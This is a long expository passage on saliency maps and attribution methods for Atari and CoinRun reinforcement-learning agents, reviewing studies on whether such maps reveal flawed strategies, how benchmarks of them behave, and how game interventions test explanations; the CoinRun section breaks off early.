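Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 students at Oregon State University to judge two Breakout agents, one trained with real hints and the other a control. The students watched videos of both agents and answered questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps added and answered again.

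| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| The agent with real hints | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

Before the students saw the maps, more of them preferred the flawed agent than preferred the sound one. Afterwards, 21 of the 31 correctly said that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. Some of the others still named the ball, because the maps highlighted both in some frames.

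The maps probably helped, but the study can't show by how much. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice for comparison, so some students may have changed their answers just because they had a second look. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 didn't pick the control agent.

The task was also easier than real oversight. The students knew they were comparing two agents, and the flaw was a row of coloured dots that don't belong in Breakout. Once a map highlights those dots, a viewer can find them suspicious without knowing anything about neural networks. If an agent misused the ball or the paddle instead, the map would highlight something that looks reasonable.

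### The Pong "kill shot"

Greydanus and colleagues also drew maps for agents with no planted flaw, trained in the usual way by trial and reward, but they had nothing to check these maps against. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) criticizes Greydanus and colleagues for verifying only the maps for which they had inserted the important feature themselves.

Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching videos, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. They changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps. As the ball approached, the policy's map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. It didn't highlight the ball until after the shot. They concluded that the agent had overfit to this opponent, learning a precise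 series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent behave predictably.

That may be right, but the same maps have another possible explanation. This agent has a memory, and if that memory already holds the ball's path from earlier frames, blurring the ball in the current frame will change little, even if the agent is tracking the ball closely. In a preliminary experiment, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the agent's memory values by 1% and found that this affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

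Testing the agent against an opponent that moves differently could help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that has memorised a routine should do badly and one that tracks the ball through memory should cope better. Greydanus and colleagues didn't run that test, so their account of the kill shot remains a guess.

### A score that mixes all the actions

Huber, Limmer and André ran numerical tests on the blur method and four others in their 2022 journal paper, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and drew maps for 1,000 states from each game. The agents were good at Breakout and Space Invaders and bad at the other two.

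These agents are *deep Q-networks*. For each action a, the network outputs a q-value q(I, a), the future reward it predicts if the agent takes that action now, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest q-value. A q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Huber and colleagues isolate the second part by using the *advantage*, the action's q-value minus the average q-value over all actions.

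A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent is about to go left, and someone blurs either the score display or the ball:

| Frame | q(left) | q(right) | q(stay) | Blur method's score | Drop in q(left) | Drop in advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Score display blurred | 7 | 6 | 5 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ball blurred | 9 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

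Blurring the score display lowers the agent's estimates of future reward, but the agent still goes left. Blurring the ball makes it go right. Yet the blur method scores the display 13.5 times as high as the ball, because it adds up the squared changes in the estimates for all the actions. Someone who read the map as an explanation of the move would wrongly conclude that the display mattered more than the ball.

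Huber and colleagues also ran the randomization test on these agents. Most methods did about as well as the best gradient maps had in earlier studies, but the blur method's maps depended little on the output layer.

Huber and colleagues tried two changes to find out why. Painting the spots black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Replacing the score with one based only on the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer. They think the original score picks up a general disturbance across the outputs. This makes sense because a spot that strongly disturbs the layer before the output layer will disturb most of the outputs whatever the output layer's weights are, and squaring the changes hides which actions went up and which went down. But the replacement score also drops the squaring, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using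 only one action.

None of this contradicts the hint-pixel result. When an agent copies its move from the hint, changing the hint changes which action the agent chooses, and a saliency score that sums changes across all the actions will detect that. Such a score can mislead when a region raises or lowers the outputs for every action together.

### SARFA, RISE and LIME

Two of the other methods are general-purpose. RISE covers random parts of the frame many times over and gives each pixel the average output from the runs in which it stayed visible:

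S(λ) = (1 / pN) Σ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

Here N is the number of random masks, p is the chance that a mask leaves a given cell uncovered, and Mᵢ(λ) is mask i's value at pixel λ. LIME divides the frame into patches of similar colour, deletes different combinations of them, and fits a simple, usually linear, model that predicts the output from which patches are present. Each patch's score is its weight in that model.

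SARFA was designed for agents, and it deals with the score-display problem directly. It first turns the q-values into probabilities and measures how far the chosen action's probability falls, Δp. It then measures how much the balance among the *other* actions shifts, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the KL divergence. The final score combines the two:

K = 1 / (1 + KL), S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

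A region scores high if covering it lowers the probability of the chosen action without much changing the relative probabilities of the others. The formula here comes from the journal version. The preprint sets K equal to the divergence itself, which would raise the score when those relative probabilities change more. In the made-up example, blurring the display lowers every q-value by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the display scores 0. The ball scores about 0.58.

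The real agents showed the same pattern. Huber and colleagues found no SARFA map for Pac-Man that marked the in-game score as relevant, but the other methods often highlighted it. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

All these methods have settings, such as patch size, which researchers often adjust by hand until the maps look reasonable. This favours plausible maps over faithful ones. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and used a numerical test to choose among those that took no more than three seconds per map.

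### Uncovering the frame pixel by pixel

That numerical test is the *insertion metric*. It starts with every pixel in a frame covered and uncovers 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in order from the highest-ranked pixels on the map to the lowest. After each step, the experimenters show the agent the partly uncovered frame and record its output for the action it originally chose. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones that matter, the output should rise early. The score is the area under the curve of output against steps, so higher is better.

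Huber and colleagues covered the pixels either with black, which is close to deleting objects because most Atari backgrounds are black, or with random values. They recorded either the q-value, to test what matters for the state's value, or the advantage, to test what matters for the choice of action. Combining these choices gave them four versions of the metric, and they ran completely random maps through each one as a baseline.

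The choice of covering made a large difference. The table gives the average q-value results for two kinds of occlusion map that differ only in the colour of the patch.

| Game | Pixels covered with | Map made with black patches | Map made with grey patches | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Random values | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
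| Frostbite | Random values | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Random values | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
| Breakout | Random values | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

Changing the covering reverses which map does better in three of the four games. When the covering was black, grey-patch maps did worse than random maps in every game, though only slightly in Frostbite. These figures are from the journal version and match the preprint.

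SARFA's results reversed in the same way. On the advantage test in Pac-Man, its maps made with black circles scored 1.70 with a black covering. With a random covering they scored −0.74, while random maps scored −0.22. Its maps made with blurred circles scored 0.23 with the black covering and 1.12 with the random one.

This is partly circular, because a method that covers patches in black finds the places where black changes the output, and a test that starts from a black frame gives it a higher score for finding them. Greydanus and colleagues had chosen blurring partly to avoid depending on a colour, but Huber and colleagues found that maps made by blurring were also sensitive to how the patches were covered.

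In the main comparison, which used a random covering and the advantage as the output, random maps scored slightly higher than the best real methods in Frostbite (0.40 against 0.38) and Space Invaders (0.89 against 0.87). The results varied so much between states (standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 for the random maps) that these gaps are not meaningful, and it would be fairer to say that no method beat chance. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion to grey and SARFA to blurring, both beat the random maps, clearly in Frostbite and by less in Space Invaders.

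The blur method did poorly in Frostbite. Its four scores were 0.58, 0.83, 0.38 and 0.20, against 0.51, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.16 for random maps. So by this metric, the method that clearly picked out the hint pixels was barely distinguishable from random maps on an ordinary agent.

The metric may be part of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested several measures of this kind on an image classifier, using four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking roughly reversed, and the edge detector was among the best even though it doesn't use the classifier at all.

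Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was fairly stable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map for one image is good, which is what an overseer investigating a bad decision needs to know. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one task, and they present the result as a warning that such measures *can* fail.

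Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant part of the frame in general, and that each measures something narrower, such as which objects' presence affected the choice of action. They advise researchers to decide what they want to know before picking a method. This is good advice for someone with a definite question, but it doesn't help much if the agent's real reason is something nobody has thought of.

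### Flaws nobody is looking for

People sometimes get ideas from saliency maps that they wouldn't have had otherwise. When Greydanus and colleagues looked at agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, the maps seemed to show the agents tracking the emptied corridors and ignoring the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. The reward problem was real whether or not they had read the maps correctly. But they already knew something was wrong with these agents because the scores were low. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this exploratory role as the main use of saliency maps for agents so far.

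A model that performs well for a bad reason is a harder case. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied such models using classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs. They linked one class to an irrelevant cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to the linked class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

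When the test image contained a tag and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted the tag, but they often did so for sound models too. With the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for flawed models and 0.76 for sound ones. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. The blur maps of the control agents had not produced this kind of false alarm.

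When the images had no tag, the maps gave no conclusive sign of the flaw, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The blurred background was difficult to detect even in images that had it. This kind of flaw isn't confined to one location, so a map that highlights the background could have many explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For flawed models, the median was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among people who saw saliency maps but had not been warned about irrelevant cues. The maps made people somewhat warier, but not enough to reject the model. The median with saliency maps was still 3 among people who had been warned. The only group that clearly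 rejected the flawed models, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance.

The 31 students did better with maps than the people in the larger study. But the students were choosing between two agents, one of which was certain to be flawed, while the people in the larger study had to decide whether a single model was good enough.

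Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the maps may contain more information than people can see. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models to recognise simple shapes. They used the maps from 70 of each to train a second network to tell flawed models from sound ones, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. The second network's accuracy was 98.7% to 100% on one set of images and 72% to 83% on another. In the first set, it was almost as accurate on images that had no cue and didn't belong to the affected class, where a person would see nothing unusual in the maps.

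This surprising result shows that people can miss evidence in a heat map. But it doesn't really solve the problem of unknown flaws, because the second network learned from dozens of models labelled as having the flaw it was meant to detect. Someone who could produce those labels would already know about the flaw.

Another approach is to specify in advance what *should* matter and treat everything else as suspect. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) compares the attention maps of several large robot-control models with masks in which experts marked the relevant parts of the scene, and finds that the models often attend to distracting objects or the background. With this method, the overseer doesn't have to guess which distraction a model will pick up. But attention weights can be large for regions that have no effect on the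 action. The paper also trains models so that their attention matches the masks, and after such training a sensible-looking attention map is no longer independent evidence that the model is sound.

Masks also can't reveal when an agent relies on a relevant object in the wrong way. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found such a flaw in Pong years after the kill-shot analysis. Their agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and chooses its moves with a decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons that a person can read. The tree mostly compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the correlation between its paddle's vertical position and the ball's is above 0.99.

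Delfosse and colleagues then checked ordinary neural-network agents trained from the screen. Their importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as most people would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, the agents' scores fell to the level of random moves.

A screen without an opponent was new to these agents, so the unfamiliar picture may explain some of the drop. But an agent that relied mainly on the ball should still have returned some shots. The opponent's paddle did matter, so the maps weren't exactly wrong, but they couldn't show that the agents were helpless without it. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the tree-based agent's list of objects, the resulting agent could play both versions of the game.

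## Testing explanations of Breakout and Amidar agents by changing the game

Delfosse and colleagues learned more about ordinary Pong agents by hiding the opponent's paddle than by looking at importance maps. Several years earlier, Atrey, Clary and Jensen had proposed making this kind of test routine in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). Under their proposal, anyone who uses a saliency map to explain an agent would also change the game and check whether the agent responds as the explanation predicts.

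Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers were using saliency maps, then tested three explanations of their own on agents that play Breakout and Amidar. The experiments supported none of the three. They concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring ideas about an agent but not for explaining it, and Saulières still refers readers to their analysis. But a map can be accurate even when an explanation based on it is false, so it matters whether the experiments refuted the maps or the explanations.

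### Forty-six claims from eleven papers

The survey covered 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of saliency map for agents. Eleven of them used a map as evidence for a claim about an agent's behaviour, and together they made 46 claims.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims proposing an explanation | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
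| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 (87%) | 3 (7%) |

Object maps work by finding each object on the screen, painting over it with the background colour, and measuring how much the agent's predicted rewards change.

All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also proposed what it had learned or why it acted as it did. For example, when the bright region in a racing game moved from the cars to the mileage counter, one paper's explanation was that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another paper's explanation was that an agent in an underwater game had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call the diver claim unfalsifiable, which seems a bit harsh, because someone could replace the diver with an enemy and check whether the agent does the same thing. But the claim as written doesn't include a result that would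 count against it.

Annasamy and Sycara (2019) were among the few to run a test. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it.

The 7% figure is weighted toward one paper, since 17 of the 46 claims quoted in the survey's appendix come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers ran a further experiment. That's still a low rate, but it reflects only a handful of research groups before 2020.

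### Changing pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why a saliency map can't test these claims by itself. In simplified form, it looks like this:

game state → pixels → network → action → next game state

The *game state* is the game's record of details such as the ball's coordinates and which bricks are left. The game draws a frame from this record, and the network receives only the frame.

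Blurring the ball changes the pixels but not the game state, which still has the ball at the same coordinates. The game can't draw a blurred ball, so the network never saw one in training, and its response to one may be poor evidence of how it plays. Changing the ball's coordinates instead makes the game draw a normal ball in a new place.

The diagram leads to three classes of intervention, depending on what changes besides the pixels:

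| Intervention | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else on the board |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that changes more than the experimenter intended. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Sliding all the bricks in Breakout to one side leaves a gap in the wall intact, so it is a fair test of a claim about gaps. But it also changes the distance from the gap to the ball, so it would be a poor test of a claim that the agent responds to gaps only when the ball is close.

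To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

To fill in the three slots, the researcher must say which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them, and what it does as a result. The researcher can then change the game in a way that preserves the concept and check whether the saliency stays with it. The trained network is fixed, so if it represents "a gap in the wall", that representation should respond to a gap anywhere.

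Atrey and colleagues ran their tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set any part of the game state. Their agents had no memory beyond the few frames in their input. They warn that repeated changes wouldn't work well on agents with memory, such as those Greydanus and colleagues studied, because those agents could remember what came before each change. In every test, Atrey and colleagues produced gradient, blur and object maps and measured an object's saliency by averaging the map over a box around it.

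### The Breakout tunnel

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. People have often described this behaviour as a deliberate strategy since a 2015 DeepMind paper made it famous.

The saliency map for one of Atrey and colleagues' Breakout frames was bright around the tunnel. This seemed to confirm an explanation that fits their template: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

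The researchers then slid the brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still didn't reappear. It didn't reappear when they mirrored the bricks either, with or without the ball and paddle. The saliency apparently depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, not just its presence.

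The Breakout test is the best known of the three tests and the least thorough. It compares a few altered frames, mostly by eye. Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues relied on manual inspection both to form their hypotheses and to check them. The objection is fair for the Breakout test, but the Amidar tests include statistics.

The Breakout test also leaves out the last part of the template. The claim was about where the agent sends the ball, but Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency. They don't report whether the agent hit the ball towards the tunnel in its new place.

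### Rewriting the score in Amidar

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player moves along the passages of a board and avoids enemies. The saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route.

They tested this by changing the score on the screen in four ways. Each test covered the first 1,000 time steps of a game, averaged over 50 runs. They recorded how far the reward and the score's saliency departed from an unaltered game, and whether the two departures were correlated:

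| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and drops by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The changes lowered the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score stayed about as salient as before. The saliency maps alone would not have shown which agents were performing poorly.

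The paper says that all but one of the object-map correlations were statistically insignificant, but its own appendix shows that only the one for the fixed score (0.041) was insignificant. All the correlations are weak, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The tests also overstate significance, because consecutive moments in a game are not independent observations. When the agent died early, the researchers froze the reward and set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps, which may account for part of the correlation.

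The more interesting result is that changing the score hurt the agent's play at all. The maps had marked the score as important, and the experiment suggests it was, but the maps didn't show how the agent used it. Suppose an agent goes left when the score is 50 and up when it is 60. Covering the score would disrupt its choice in either case, so the score is bright on both maps. If someone changes the score from 50 to 60, the agent goes up when it should go left, and the map looks the same.

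The real agent probably wasn't that simple. A fixed score should ruin a lookup table as thoroughly as resets or random numbers would, but Atrey and colleagues single out the resets and random numbers as the changes that degraded play. The lower rewards could also have come from unfamiliar frames. Changing the game state avoids smeared balls because the game draws each frame properly, but it can still produce combinations that are new to the agent, such as a half-finished board with a score of zero, which never appears in normal play. That may have been enough to disrupt its play.

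### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues based their last test on an impression they had while watching Amidar, that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player. This would fit an agent that had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies.

They measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. In the table below, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient, as the explanation predicts. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.01 or less.

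| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

Two of the five object-map correlations from ordinary play are significant, in opposite directions, although the paper describes these results as showing no correlation. The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint. With 1,000 frames, a correlation that large could not have the listed p-value of 0.35, but −0.030 would.

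The text also reports no correlation for the blur maps, but all five blur-map correlations from ordinary play are significant and in the predicted direction. They are modest, with the strongest accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The original impression therefore had some support, at least with blur maps.

This is a stronger case for intervening on the game than the paper itself makes. The blur maps showed a real pattern in ordinary play, but moving the enemies mostly removed it. One would expect this if the pattern had another cause, such as close encounters tending to happen in parts of the board where everything is more salient. A researcher with only the recorded games would have had five significant results supporting a false explanation.

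Enemy 1, however, still showed a small effect in the predicted direction. It was salient most often and so provided the most data. The object-map figures imply only about 110 to 150 observations for each of the other four enemies, too few to reliably detect an effect that small.

### A policy tied to one place

A perfectly accurate saliency map could produce the Breakout result, which is often taken as evidence against saliency maps. For example, an agent could have learned only one trick, sending the ball through a gap at the right end of the wall. One of its outputs could be 3R + 0L, where R is 1 if there is a gap on the right and L is 1 if there is a gap on the left.

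Filling in a gap on the right changes this output by 3, while filling in one on the left has no effect, so an accurate map is bright only for a gap on the right. If an experimenter moves the tunnel from right to left, the saliency will vanish. This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, even though the map was accurate for both positions.

Atrey and colleagues base their test on the premise that learned policies "should be semantically invariant", meaning that they should treat a tunnel as a tunnel wherever it is. Training doesn't guarantee this if the tunnel nearly always appears in the same place. They acknowledge that an agent's concepts may differ from a person's, and they conclude that saliency maps can't be trusted to show causal relationships between *human* concepts and an agent's behaviour. The experiments support this conclusion much better than they support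 the idea that the maps are wrong about the network.

Watching where the agent sends the ball would help separate the possibilities:

| | The agent aims at the moved tunnel | The agent doesn't aim at the moved tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| **Saliency follows the tunnel** | The explanation survives | The saliency gives a false impression of aiming |
| **Saliency doesn't follow the tunnel** | The map has missed something | The map may be right and the explanation too broad |

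The Breakout test puts the agent in the bottom row without showing which column it belongs in.

Later work makes the right-hand column plausible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) overwrote values in the memory of Atari games as they ran, making changes that people should cope with easily. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they shifted the player's shields by one or three pixels.

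In one comparison, agents and people played an altered version of each of 15 games. The people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes before being tested on both versions, and they scored higher on the altered version in 13 games. IMPALA, the most robust neural-network agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the altered games, and the other neural-network agents did worse. If agents depend this much on the details of their training games, it would not be surprising for a Breakout agent to respond to a tunnel in only one place.

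Blüml and colleagues also tested Pong agents in a version where the opponent stays visible but stops following the ball after returning it. The agents did worse in this version too. An unfamiliar picture is a less likely explanation here than when the opponent is hidden, so this result is better evidence that the agents used the opponent's position to locate the ball.

But a drop in performance shows only that some part of the change mattered. A game can be changed in hundreds of ways, so an overseer needs some idea of which changes to try.

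### Adding up saliency by object

Beylier, Selder and colleagues use saliency maps to supply those ideas. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in 2025, they accept the criticism that people tell stories about individual maps and rarely test those stories. To address this, they reduce the maps to a few numbers, compare those numbers between agents and during training, repeat the measurement with other kinds of map, and check the results against behaviour.

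The numbers form an *attention profile*, which gives the share of saliency that falls on each object. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the attention modules inside some networks. The researchers first list the objects to measure, such as the ball, paddle, bricks and score, and label their pixels in 50 frames. They then use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to assign a relevance to each unit in the last hidden layer, and they keep the units that together account for at least 90% of the total. Finally, they trace each of those units back to the pixels. The profile value for object j is

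h(j) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),

where N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k in frame x, and Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of unit k's relevance that lands on object j.

Suppose that in one frame, one unit has 60% of the relevance, and 70% of that comes from the bricks. Another unit has the remaining 40%, and 20% of that comes from the bricks. The bricks' share of the total relevance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%.

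The frames stay the same throughout training, so any change in the profile must come from the network's weights. This helps with the problem that some saliency maps mostly trace edges, because the profile of a map that showed only edges would stay flat as the agent learned.

### Recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues trained Breakout agents with four common algorithms, using the same network design for each. DQN and QR-DQN learn to predict the future reward from each action, while A2C and PPO train the policy directly alongside a value estimate.

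At first the profiles developed in much the same way. Before the agents began scoring noticeably better, the shares for the bricks and the score fell while those for the ball and paddle rose. Later the bricks' share climbed to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

This suggested an obvious test, which was to change the colour of the bricks. They measured the effect as

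Δr = (reward after the change − reward before) / reward before,

so an agent that falls from 400 points to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1, which is almost total failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed around 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The DQN and QR-DQN agents were therefore not just fragile to any change of colour.

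The game scores would not have shown this. QR-DQN agents scored about 400 points in the normal game, as did A2C and PPO agents. Only the DQN agents did worse, at about 200.

Still, the four algorithms differ in many ways, any of which might explain why two of them failed. To narrow this down, Beylier and colleagues changed one part of DQN and QR-DQN, the *replay buffer*, which stores past experience that the algorithms train on repeatedly. They varied its size from 100 to a million steps. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker in QR-DQN. With only three agents per setting, this is fairly preliminary, but it connects the profile to behaviour within one algorithm.

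Saliency maps were more useful in this experiment than in the Breakout tunnel test because they were used to support a more modest claim. The profiles suggested that some agents depended heavily on how the bricks looked, and the recolouring showed that they did. This claim didn't require the agents to understand bricks or aim at them.

### Pong with two balls

Beylier and colleagues also built their own version of Pong to test whether the reward determines which objects become salient. One group of agents played with a single ball. A second group had an extra ball worth no points. A third group had the same two balls but gained a point for hitting the extra one and lost a point for missing it.

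By the end of training, the original ball had the larger share in the agents' profiles in the second group, and the extra ball had the larger share in the third. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share.

That agreement is less impressive because most people would make the same prediction from the rewards alone. An agent that earns points by hitting the extra ball should go for it. The agents for which the extra ball was worthless are more informative. The ball still had some of the saliency in their profiles, and they sometimes went for it in the trials, though their rewards give no obvious reason to expect this.

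The paper reports that swapping the balls' colours made no difference and concludes that the preference did not come from colour. According to its appendix, the researchers did this by training new agents with the colours reversed. The result shows that neither colour attracts agents by itself, but not what a trained agent uses to tell the balls apart. Testing that would require swapping the colours after training.

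In another study, agents used a simulated human arm to press one of four coloured buttons. They could use both vision and signals about the arm's positions and forces. When the buttons stayed in the same places, the arm signals had a larger share of the saliency than vision did, perhaps because the agents had learned the positions by something like muscle memory. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres had a larger share of saliency on the buttons. The difference was significant with LRP (p = 0.009) but inconclusive with gradient maps. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents trained with fixed buttons had overfitted to those positions. Moving the buttons for these agents would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

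### How far to trust the profiles

The main profiles use a version of LRP that Sixt and colleagues found to be almost independent of a network's later layers, even in a six-layer network. The Breakout networks are about that size, so tracing different hidden units back to the screen might give nearly the same map each time. If so, the profile would mostly describe the early layers.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout measurements with plain gradients, averaged gradients and the blur method. All three gave a high share for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN agents, which is reassuring because the methods don't have the same fault. But the team adapted each method to measure effects on the last hidden layer rather than the agent's output. The agreement therefore shows that information about the bricks strongly affects that layer, but not what the output layer does with it. The recolouring test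 measures how the agent plays, which also depends on the output layer, so it provides most of the evidence that the agents relied on the bricks.

The paper's reason for preferring LRP is also a bit worrying. In the two-ball study, the other methods placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while LRP placed more on the objects. This makes LRP maps easier to read, but an agent might be using the background.

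An object's size also affects its share. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, its share was much higher even before training began. Comparing two agents on the same frames largely avoids this problem, but it remains when comparing objects within one profile. If a large wall of bricks had a 60% share and a tiny ball had 20%, that wouldn't mean the bricks mattered three times as much.

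The list of objects limits what a profile can reveal. A profile that listed only the ball, paddle, bricks and score would have no entry for Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels. Beylier and colleagues suggest that software for automatically dividing an image into objects could help. They acknowledge that a profile can also obscure relationships between objects, such as distances and speeds, and the software would help less with those. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues' decision tree relied on one such relationship, the vertical distance between the paddles.

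## What attribution showed about a CoinRun agent, and what it did when the coin moved

The attention profiles from the Breakout study cover only objects that a person has listed in advance. In 2020, a different team tried to get the list from the network itself, using an agent that plays the game CoinRun. They found features inside the network that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles, and confirmed two of them by editing the network's weights. When other researchers moved the coin, the same agent ran past it, even though the coin feature raised the agent's value estimate, which had suggested that the agent was pursuing the coin.

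### Finding features in a hidden layer

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. The game generates each level from scratch, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. But the coin is always at the far right, next to the wall that ends the level.

The 2020 team trained their agent for about 2 billion time steps with PPO. It received one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and had no memory, but two shaded squares in the corner of the frame showed its speed. Because the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, its value estimate was roughly the probability that it would finish the level, slightly discounted for delay. The agent failed on fewer than 1% of levels.

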